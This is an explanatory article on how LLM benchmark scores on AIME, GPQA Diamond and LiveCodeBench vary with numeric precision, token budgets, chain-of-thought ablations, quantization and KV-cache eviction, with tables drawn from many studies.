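Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. These are the standard deviations of the AIME 2024 scores, in percentage points, for two 16-bit formats and the more precise 32-bit format:

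| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens. The other two were limited to 2,048, so small differences had fewer tokens in which to grow. When the first model ran in BF16, the length of its answers to the same AIME question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The same model's score on LiveCodeBench's easy problems had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points.

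A temperature-zero score in BF16 can therefore vary as much as the score from a single run with random sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the same 7B model with ordinary sampling.

Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding adds to the variation even when researchers average many random runs, but their AIME results are weak evidence for this. For the 7B model in BF16, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.4 for averages of 64. Ordinary sampling alone would give about 1.6 and 0.8. With 64 runs, scores varied more in the more precise FP32 format than in BF16. Averaging seems to remove most of the variation caused by rounding, along with the rest of the randomness.

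A change in the text doesn't always change the result. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two 16-bit formats on models of up to seven billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of answers differed somewhere in their wording. For one 3B model, 19% of grade-school mathematics answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On the short programs of HumanEval, the same model wrote identical text in only 26.2% of cases but had the same pass or fail result in 97.6%.

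### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The simplest remedy is to do all the calculations in 32 bits, but Yuan and colleagues report that this takes twice the memory and time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

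Du and colleagues instead repeat only the last step of the calculation in 32 bits, and only when the top two tokens are almost tied, which happens at about 1% of generation steps. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points with less than 4% extra delay. The method stopped helping when the server handled eight or more requests at once.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the sums so that it no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 of its Feynman answers then came out the same. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, now have modes based on similar ideas. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones, while their own system took 1.04 to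 1.17 times as long. They also found that in SGLang's standard mode, changing only the server load changed the model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K.

Fixing the batch doesn't fully prevent mismatches. *Vosti* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, reports that both programs' special modes still gave mismatched results when the server split up a prompt differently or reused stored work. The new system passed all 5,488 of its exact comparisons. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a less computationally demanding approach that generates text at full speed. It checks the text only when a request needs a repeatable answer, and goes back if the check fails.

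Exact repeatability helps with checking someone else's result or tracking down a fault. It doesn't make one run a better estimate of a model's ability, because repeating the run gives the same lucky or unlucky answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several random runs when there is enough computing power, and using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero.

### Developers' scores and independent ones

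Developers choose the settings for their own tests, so they could report unusually good results. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond by comparing published scores for eight models with its own runs:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
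| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It found no sign, for example, that developers were reporting majority-vote results as single-attempt scores.

The comparison rules out large exaggerations better than small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so only a gap of about 4 to 6 points would have counted as significant. These errors seem to include the luck of which questions are on the test (R1's, for example, equals √(0.717 × 0.283/198), or 3.2 points). But Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so a smaller gap could be real.

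Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If there were no bias, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores have a small advantage. Changing the order of the answer options can shift scores by much more.

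Different groups also get similar AIME scores for the same model when they average enough runs. For DeepSeek's 1.5B model on AIME 2024, DeepSeek reported 28.9%, Hochlehnert and colleagues got 28.7%, and Zhu and colleagues got 31.2%.

### Strong models near the ceiling

Most of these experiments used small models from 2025 that solved between a quarter and three quarters of the AIME problems, the range where scores vary most. By the variance formula in the previous section, the standard deviation between runs of a 30-problem AIME is at most 9.1 points when the average score is 50%, 4.0 points at 95% and 2.6 points at 98%. On GPQA Diamond, the limit falls from 3.6 points at 50% to 1.5 at 95%. A 23-point swing between runs would therefore be very unlikely for today's best models.

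But the gaps between those models are small too. A model that averages 97% on AIME misses about one problem per run, so its score will often be 93.3%, 96.7% or 100%. Distinguishing it from a model that averages 98% could take about 60 runs of each, and even then the result would apply only to the 30 problems tested.

Rounding's effect on strong models' scores is less clear. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment shows that rounding changes the text a very large model writes, but didn't measure accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested only models with seven and eight billion parameters on AIME. A model that can solve a problem in several ways may reach the right answer even when rounding changes which token it picks, so the effect on its score is probably smaller.

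Faults in the test set-up don't necessarily shrink as models improve. Gao and colleagues found an input fault in LiveCodeBench's marking software. Running a model more times would not have revealed it, because the fault would have affected every run.

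## Experiments that change how long a model may write

R1-Zero's answers got longer as its AIME score rose, but training also changed the model in other ways, so the longer answers may not have caused the improvement. A better test is to take a trained model and change only how much it may write or how many attempts it gets.

### More attempts, more tokens

OpenAI published an early result of this kind with o1 in 2024. Its post includes a graph of o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with each multiplication of the computing power used to answer. It also gives the scores from a majority vote over 64 attempts:

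| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Voting raised o1's score by 8.9 points on AIME but by only 0.7 on GPQA Diamond. Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common answer but not its only one. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and scatters its mistakes over many numbers, the most common of 64 answers will almost always be right. If it gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, the vote will usually be wrong. An AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers, while a GPQA question has only three, one of which may be a tempting mistake. Voting also brought o1-preview, an early version of o1, level with o1 on GPQA Diamond, so o1's lead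 there seems to have come mostly from answering more consistently.

According to Stanford lecture slides (2026), voting stops helping before 100 attempts. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score further, to 93%, by having it answer each problem 1,000 times and using a learned scoring function, a separately trained program that rates answers, to choose the best one. Unlike pass@1,000, this method submits a single answer per problem, so a lucky guess counts only if the scoring program picks it. But it uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

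Choosing well among a model's answers also raises scores in programming. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra programming training and tested it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when software selected the most promising programs, and an average of 156 when they were selected at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

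In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled how long a model reasoned in a single attempt. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. To stop its reasoning early, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model had to answer. To make it reason longer, they removed that marker whenever the model produced it and added the word "Wait". Asking the model for a certain length worked badly because it couldn't count its own tokens reliably.

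Without this control, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Making it continue twice raised this to 16, and further continuations raised it to 17, but the gains had levelled off by the sixth. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 50% to 57%. The gain is only two problems, from runs at temperature zero. If only those two results changed, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 57.6% to 59.6%, a gain of four questions. "Hmm" and "Alternatively" worked as well there as "Wait".

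DeepSeek's R1 update in May 2025 brought a larger gain. The new version, R1-0528, scored 87.5% on AIME 2025, up from 70%, and its average answer grew from 12,000 tokens to 23,000. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* lists a rise from 71.5% to 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, and VentureBeat reported a rise from 63.5% to 73.3% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek credits deeper thinking, but according to The Decoder, the company had also improved its algorithms and used more computing power. There are no results for the new model limited to the old length. The update is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of length than the much smaller gain in the s1 experiment.

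### How a token limit turns into a score

Because unfinished answers usually get no credit, a score under a tight token limit measures how concisely a model can work as well as its ability to solve the problems. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, using the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They also trained a copy of the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, limiting each answer to about 8,000 tokens.

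| Token budget (thousands) | Original model, answers cut off | Original model, accuracy | Model trained with the 8,000 limit, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32 | 33.3% | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64 | 6.7% | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The original model's score rose from almost nothing to 78.8% with no change to the model. With 32,000 tokens, it finished about 67% of its answers and got 65% right. Nearly every answer it finished was therefore correct, and its score at that budget mostly reflects how often it finished in time. The two columns don't match exactly because they appear to come from different numbers of runs.

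The right token limit also depends on the test. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same model reached the limit on 0.5% of GPQA Diamond questions and 52% of LiveCodeBench problems. Even with 64,000 tokens, it failed to finish 45% of its LiveCodeBench answers.

When Zavidnyi and colleagues cut the model off at 4,000 tokens and made it answer immediately, its score rose by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on LiveCodeBench and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. Guessing would account for about 24 points of the GPQA gain, because the model had failed to finish 96% of those questions and random letters would have been right on a quarter of them. The other 32 points suggest that the model had often made progress towards the answer and was still checking or reconsidering it.

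### Models that learn to stop early

Comparing two models at a single token budget can be misleading, as the last column of the table shows. The trained model beat the original by 41 points at 8,000 tokens but trailed it by 22 points at 64,000. Testing both models only at the training limit would have shown a large improvement and missed the loss at 64,000 tokens.

During training, an answer that hit the limit earned no reward, so the model learned to write less, and it kept writing less when given a larger budget. At the largest budget, the models trained this way averaged about 6,200 tokens per AIME answer, compared with 27,300 for the original. The same reversal happened in all 18 of the main training runs, which covered models from three companies and two training limits for each.

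Zavidnyi and colleagues then looked for the cause by training the original model on its own correct solutions. Training on solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens did no harm, and the model scored 83.0% when allowed 64,000 tokens. Training on solutions that the researchers had cut off at 4,000 tokens and given a forced answer lowered the score to 40.4%. Both sets were short, so the damage came from teaching the model to stop mid-reasoning.

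Making a model write more didn't undo the damage from training it with a 4,000-token limit. When the model tried to finish, the researchers added "Wait" up to four times, as in the s1 experiment. It wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 extra tokens, but its AIME score at the largest budget didn't change.

The loss was also much smaller on the other two tests. On GPQA Diamond, training with the 8,000-token limit cut the average answer from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 and lowered the score by 2.2 points at the largest budget. On LiveCodeBench, it cut the average answer from 38,320 tokens to 8,310 and lowered the score by 1.0 point. Differences this small could be due to chance. At least for this model, long answers seem to matter far more for AIME than for the other two tests, even though it wrote its longest answers on LiveCodeBench.

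### Why long answers are more often wrong

A model's longest answers are usually its least accurate. Raising Qwen3.5-4B's budget from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens let it finish another 27% of its answers, but its accuracy rose by only 13 points. So about half of these longer answers were right, compared with nearly all of the shorter ones. The larger budget still helped, because without it the model would have got no credit for any of them. They were wrong more often because the problems that needed more than 32,000 tokens were harder.

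Comparing short and long answers to the same questions removes some of this effect. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, did this with eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. They split the questions into an easier half and a harder half, and used only those that had both short and long answers. These are the results for five reasoning models:

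| Model | Easier questions, short answers | Easier questions, long answers | Harder questions, short answers | Harder questions, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| R1-32B (trained on R1's answers) | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On easier questions, all five models did better with short answers. On harder ones, the pattern depended on the model. R1 still did better with short answers, but Qwen3-32B was right about twice as often when it wrote a long one.

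Agarwal and colleagues conclude that some models can sustain long reasoning and others can't, probably because of how developers trained them. They put R1-32B in the first group, but long answers give it an advantage of only one point on harder questions. In a separate experiment, they had each model answer every question eight times and kept only the shortest or the longest answers. On AIME 2024, R1-32B scored 83.3% with its shortest answers and 53.3% with its longest, which doesn't fit their classification. Qwen3-32B's scores of 40.0% with its shortest answers and 83.3% with its longest do fit.

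Token limits may also have affected some of the comparisons. Qwen3-235B, a model without special reasoning training, had a limit of about 5,000 tokens. Its long answers to harder questions were right 20% of the time, compared with 51% for its short ones, but some of the long ones had probably reached the limit before finishing.

Even a comparison within one question can't show that length does harm, because a mistake can make an answer longer. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers until all of them were below a chosen length. Accuracy was higher with stricter limits, although getting every answer under 3,500 tokens took 655 tries on average. In one problem that the model solved under a 4,000-token limit but not under an 8,000-token one, the shorter answer went straight to the right approach, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suspect that short answers tend to be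 those in which the model took the right approach from the start, in which case cutting off the longer answers wouldn't make them right.

### When extra writing does lower accuracy

Forcing a model to keep writing is a fairer test of whether extra length hurts accuracy, and it sometimes does lower the score. When Muennighoff and colleagues twice removed the end marker without adding a word such as "Wait", accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. Those drops amount to 14 questions on MATH-500 and five on GPQA Diamond, so the GPQA result in particular is weak evidence. They also found that too many forced continuations could make the model repeat itself in a loop. When they asked it to use up to 512 steps, it exceeded the maximum length it could handle on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and its score dropped sharply.

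Agarwal and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Gema and colleagues (2025), who designed artificial tasks, such as counting objects in a text full of distractions, to expose particular weaknesses. Longer reasoning could reinforce mistakes on these tasks and lower accuracy. Because the tasks were designed to bring out such failures, the results don't show how often extra reasoning lowers accuracy on AIME or GPQA Diamond.

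More computing power can also be wasted without making answers longer. In beam search, the software keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that keeping more partial answers left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. With plenty of computing power, an ordinary majority vote was the best method for every type of model they tested. It also beat a vote among only the longest answers, which takes just as much computing power because the model still has to write all the answers.

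### Budgets of millions of tokens

The budgets on AIME are small by the standards of newer tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per task. On some tasks the models could use tools, and software summarised earlier work when it became too long to keep in full. Models could also submit answers repeatedly. The table compares the gains over the budgets that testers typically use:

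| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

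A larger budget helped a lot on two of the tests and hardly at all on the others. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. The gains also don't come purely from longer thinking. A task counted as solved once any submission was right, so the measure is partly a form of pass@k, unlike an AIME score based on a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when software told the models whether each submission was correct and 8.3 points when it didn't.

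The five tests don't include AIME, GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench, so the figures don't transfer directly to those benchmarks, but the reasoning about limits does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *More compute, more capability* that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do. It also found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. That finding comes from cybersecurity and software tasks, but Qwen3.5-4B's results on AIME follow a similar pattern.

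Noam Brown argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single scores hide important trends and that evaluators should plot performance against the computing power used. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers a score at one fixed level of spending good enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off early, but less useful if it keeps rising.

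A single budget of 32,000 tokens is probably enough by METR's standard for Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA Diamond, where the model finishes nearly every answer. On AIME, doubling the budget adds another 13 points, so 32,000 tokens isn't enough and Brown's proposal is worth the extra work for this model.

A graph of score against cost can also look quite different from one of score against tokens. Suppose two models both score 80%. One writes 10,000 tokens per problem at $10 per million, and the other writes 30,000 at $1 per million. The second writes three times as much but costs 3 cents per problem instead of 10. Someone choosing a model would probably care more about the cost, while someone studying how models reason would want the token counts.

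A rising curve can also mean two different things, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests. Some tasks require more work, so even an efficient solver needs more tokens for them. In other cases, a model makes up for limited ability by searching for longer, often with poor returns. In one example from the post, eight times the computing power only doubles the length of task a model can manage. A solution to a large software project can't be shorter than the code itself, but an AIME answer is a single number, which a sufficiently able model could in principle give without writing any working.

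### Do the written steps matter?

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested how much of the written reasoning a model needs in order to give its final answer. They collected finished chains of thought from three models, damaged them in various ways, and gave each model its own chains back. The model then had to answer immediately. CodeElo, the third test in the table, uses programming problems from Codeforces. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

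| Reasoning given to the model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Lines in random order | 90.9% | 71.2% | 43.4% |
| Words in random order | 62.2% | 55.6% | 31.1% |
| Tokens in random order | 3.3% | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| None | 4.0% | 44.4% | 21.8% |

Shuffling the lines made almost no difference on AIME, but the three models lost 2.5, 6.9 and 9.6 points on the programming problems. The paper's summary is therefore wrong that shuffling lowers scores by less than half a point on all three tests.

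When Chen and colleagues replaced every letter in the reasoning with a block symbol, leaving only numbers and other symbols, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME rose to 96.0%. Hiding the correct answer wherever it appeared lowered accuracy to 73.3%, and hiding every digit lowered it to zero.

These results are less surprising given that a finished chain of thought can contain the answer several times. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be more than 16, because b is above 9, so it is 28 or 56. That makes b 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. In the paper's example, the model states the answer seven times. Shuffling the lines keeps all seven statements in the text, and the model only has to find the number.

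This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B still got 73.3% with the answer hidden, presumably because it could redo the last step from the remaining numbers. But the experiment tests only whether a model can read an answer from reasoning that already exists. The model wrote that reasoning in order, each step building on earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test whether it could have written less or worked in a different order.

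The bottom row is a better test of whether models need to write at all. Given no reasoning and unable to write any, GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.0% on AIME, and the other two models, which had scored 78.0% and 88.7% with their original reasoning, scored zero. The three models still scored 36% to 47% on GPQA Diamond, which by the guessing formula is equivalent to solving roughly 15% to 30% of the questions. Written working is therefore nearly essential for these models on AIME, but they can answer some GPQA Diamond questions from what they already know or can work out internally.

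Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this internal ability on a much larger scale in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for a task that the model gets right half of the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 1,500 tokens of reasoning on such tasks.

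The estimate could be too high or too low. For some benchmarks, Ward and colleagues had no human times and used estimates from another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions test memory more than reasoning. But reasoning models have had little practice answering immediately, so they might do better with other prompts or more practice.

Ward and colleagues found that this time has doubled about once a year. METR had earlier estimated that it doubled about every six months for software tasks with written reasoning. From this comparison, Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

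Students have an average of 12 minutes for each AIME problem. Without writing, GPT-5.5 succeeds half of the time on tasks that take people 3 minutes. The easiest AIME problems take good students much less than 12 minutes, so a model may already be able to solve a few of them without writing. If the trend continues, Ward and colleagues expect the length of task that models can do half of the time without writing to reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An average AIME problem would come within that limit between those dates. But the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days, so the date is very uncertain.

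## Tests of compressed and modified models

Compression can spoil a model's long answers while barely affecting its short ones, so engineers test compressed models on AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. They may store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits, limit how much of its own earlier text it keeps in memory, or change how it uses that text.

### How small errors could add up

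Suppose an alteration gives every token a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an error that ruins the answer, and these errors are independent. An answer of L tokens then escapes with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^L.

This is 99.5% for an answer of 500 tokens and 82% for one of 20,000. If a model were otherwise always right, the fault would lower its score by half a point on a test with 500-token answers, which few tests are large enough to detect, and by 18 points on a test with 20,000-token answers.

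Models can repair errors, though. If a model repaired nine out of ten, 98% of its 20,000-token answers would survive. Errors may also come in clusters. If the same number of errors came in groups of four, they would spoil fewer answers, and about 95% would survive without repairs.

The risk also varies from token to token. Lotfi and colleagues gave an original model and its compressed copy the same text and compared the probabilities they assigned to the next token. The probabilities differed least on mathematical symbols and formatting, and most where the original model was uncertain, which is also where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are most likely to appear.

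Early tokens may be especially vulnerable to compression errors. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that the values passing through a reasoning model fluctuate most at the start of its answer, which makes them harder to compress accurately. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the first mistake in compressed models' failed solutions tended to come early and spoil the later steps. If early tokens are more vulnerable, the ten-thousandth token adds less risk than the formula implies.

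### Storing numbers with fewer bits

A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 3-bit number only 8. If a group of weights runs from −0.7 to 0.7, the available values are about 0.09 apart with 4 bits and 0.2 apart with 3. The software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. It can also round the activations (the intermediate values a model computes) and the contents of the KV cache.

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu and colleagues compressed DeepSeek's distilled models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. They called a compression setting lossless if it lowered the average score by no more than one point.

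All the distilled Qwen models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, met this standard with 8-bit weights, activations and cache under the best compression method for each. Compressing only the weights to 4 bits lowered scores by 0.8 points for the largest model and 1.4 for the smallest. With 3-bit weights, the largest lost 3.2 points and the smallest lost more than 10.

An average can hide a larger loss on one test. These are the results for the 32B model with weights, activations and cache all in 4 bits:

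| Test | Original | 4 bits throughout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 95.0% | −1.4 |
| AIME, 2022 to 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | −4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 59.1% | −6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.9% | 54.9% | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues use the three mathematics tests to argue that compression does more harm on harder problems. Their other models also show this pattern clearly, but this example alone is weak evidence because the AIME loss is five problems out of 120. LiveCodeBench, where models usually give the longest answers of the five tests, shows no loss.

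Engineers may still accept a lower score from compression if the alternative is a smaller model. Compressed to 3 bits per weight, QwQ-32B takes up about as much memory as an uncompressed 7B model, but it scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

Some failures are obvious without a long test. One method of storing the 7B model's cache in 4 bits reduced its GSM8K score from 91.4% to 0.7%. With this method, the model scored 28.8% on GPQA Diamond, close to random guessing.

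Milder damage is easier to miss. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the same 7B model with GPTQ, which rounds the weights layer by layer and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate. The last column of the table applies the formula above in reverse. It uses the length of the original model's answers to give the average number of tokens per fatal error that would account for the 3-bit model's loss.

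| Test | Original | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | Tokens per fatal error (3-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 170,000 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 165,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 56,000 |
| AIME | 45.6% | 45.6% | 30.0% | 30,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7% | 38.4% | 27.2% | 50,000 |

The implied risk per token, in the last column, is more than five times as high on AIME as on GSM8K, whereas a constant risk would give the same number in every row. At the GSM8K rate, the AIME score would have fallen only to about 42%. The estimates are rough, especially for GSM8K, where the loss was about 13 questions out of 1,319, but a constant risk per token fits these results poorly.

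The most likely explanation for the 4-bit model's rise from 50.0% to 58.1% on GPQA Diamond is that the original had an unlucky run and the compressed copy a lucky one. The difference of 16 questions is slightly more than the usual margin of error, but the table it comes from compares 28 compressed models with their originals on five tests each. About seven of those 140 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by chance even if compression had no effect. Both scores also fall within the range that Zhu and colleagues got from repeated runs of the uncompressed 7B model.

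The same caution applies to losses. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/90, so they appear to come from one attempt at each of 90 problems. The 3-bit model solved 14 fewer of these than the original. A loss of three or four would not be convincing, but a loss of 14 is probably real, particularly as the model also solved 28 fewer problems on LiveCodeBench.

### Comparing compression methods in late 2026

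Researchers still use the newest AIME exams to compare ways of compressing small models. In November 2026, *CodeQuant2* reported these results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, with its weights and activations in 4 bits. SqueezeLLM and CodeQuant are earlier methods, and HumanEval is an older test of writing short programs.

| Version | GSM8K | AIME 2026 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
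|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2% | 70.8% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| SqueezeLLM | 90.8% | 15.8% | 69.5% | 15.8% |
| CodeQuant | 92.9% | 36.7% | 90.2% | 46.4% |
| CodeQuant2 | 93.8% | 61.3% | 94.5% | 61.4% |

The last two methods differ by less than a point on GSM8K but by almost 25 points on AIME 2026. AIME is also more sensitive to the details of a method. CodeQuant2 adjusts its compression using samples of text that the original model wrote. Using the first 768 tokens of each sample instead of the first 256 lowered the AIME 2026 score from 61.3% to 49.6%, while the GSM8K score stayed at about 94%. Of the five lengths tested, 256 tokens did best on the same tests that the paper reports, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

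The gap varies by model. With CodeQuant2, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning kept its AIME 2026 score of 25.0% but lost about five points on LiveCodeBench.

### Compressed models that keep writing

Heavy compression often makes a model's answers longer as well as less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that answer length changed little under mild compression but grew under aggressive settings, especially in small models. Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern. The most extreme case was DeepSeek's 1.5B model with its weights compressed to 3 bits by a method called AWQ. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average chain of thought grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

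Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by type, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the right answer but didn't give it as the final one. Overthinking accounted for 19 of the original model's 72 errors and 139 of the compressed model's 265. In one example, the compressed model correctly found that the largest eight-digit binary number is 255, then went on to other possible meanings of "eight-digit" and never finished.

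Making 50 hesitation words less likely reduced overthinking errors from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. Most of the errors remained, so overthinking was only part of the problem. Lotfi and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty strengths after seeing the scores, so the reported improvement is somewhat larger than a user should expect.

These results don't fully fit the idea that tiny errors build up until the answer is wrong. In many of the failures, the model had done enough correct work to answer the question but then failed to stop. The final answer alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model lost mathematical ability, but counting tokens and unfinished answers would help tell the two apart.

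### Deleting part of the model's memory

While a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. To choose the next token, it compares the current position with the keys and mixes the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This process is attention, and the stored keys and values form the KV cache. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025) calculate in *R-KV* that the cache of DeepSeek's Llama-based 8B model grows to 4.1 gigabytes over 32,000 tokens, compared with 15.5 gigabytes for the model itself. A server needs a separate cache for each answer it is writing.

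KV cache eviction limits this memory by deleting the entries that seem least useful. *KV-Rescue* (2026) explains that the model can't consult a deleted entry unless the software recomputes or retrieves it. Many older methods deleted parts of a long prompt before the model started its answer. That saves almost no memory on an AIME problem, because the prompt is short and nearly all of the cache holds the model's own reasoning. The software has to delete entries as the model writes, before it is clear which ones the model will need. *AvoKV-E* (2026) warns that an eviction method can treat an entry as "not useful" when it is only "not yet read".

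R-KV decides what to delete every 128 tokens. It gives each entry an importance score I, based on how much attention the latest tokens pay to it, and a redundancy score R, based on how similar its key is to the others. It then keeps the entries with the highest values of

0.1 × I − 0.9 × R.

Scoring by attention alone can fill the cache with repetition, because repeated passages attract attention to each other. Cai and colleagues found the smallest cache that matched the full one in their tests, using 64 answers to every question:

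| Model | Test | Average answer (tokens) | Cache needed (tokens) | Share of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | MATH-500 | 2,979 | 1,024 | 34% |
| Llama 8B | AIME 2024 | 15,536 | 1,536 | 10% |
| Qwen 14B | MATH-500 | 2,833 | 1,536 | 54% |
| Qwen 14B | AIME 2024 | 12,402 | 3,072 | 25% |

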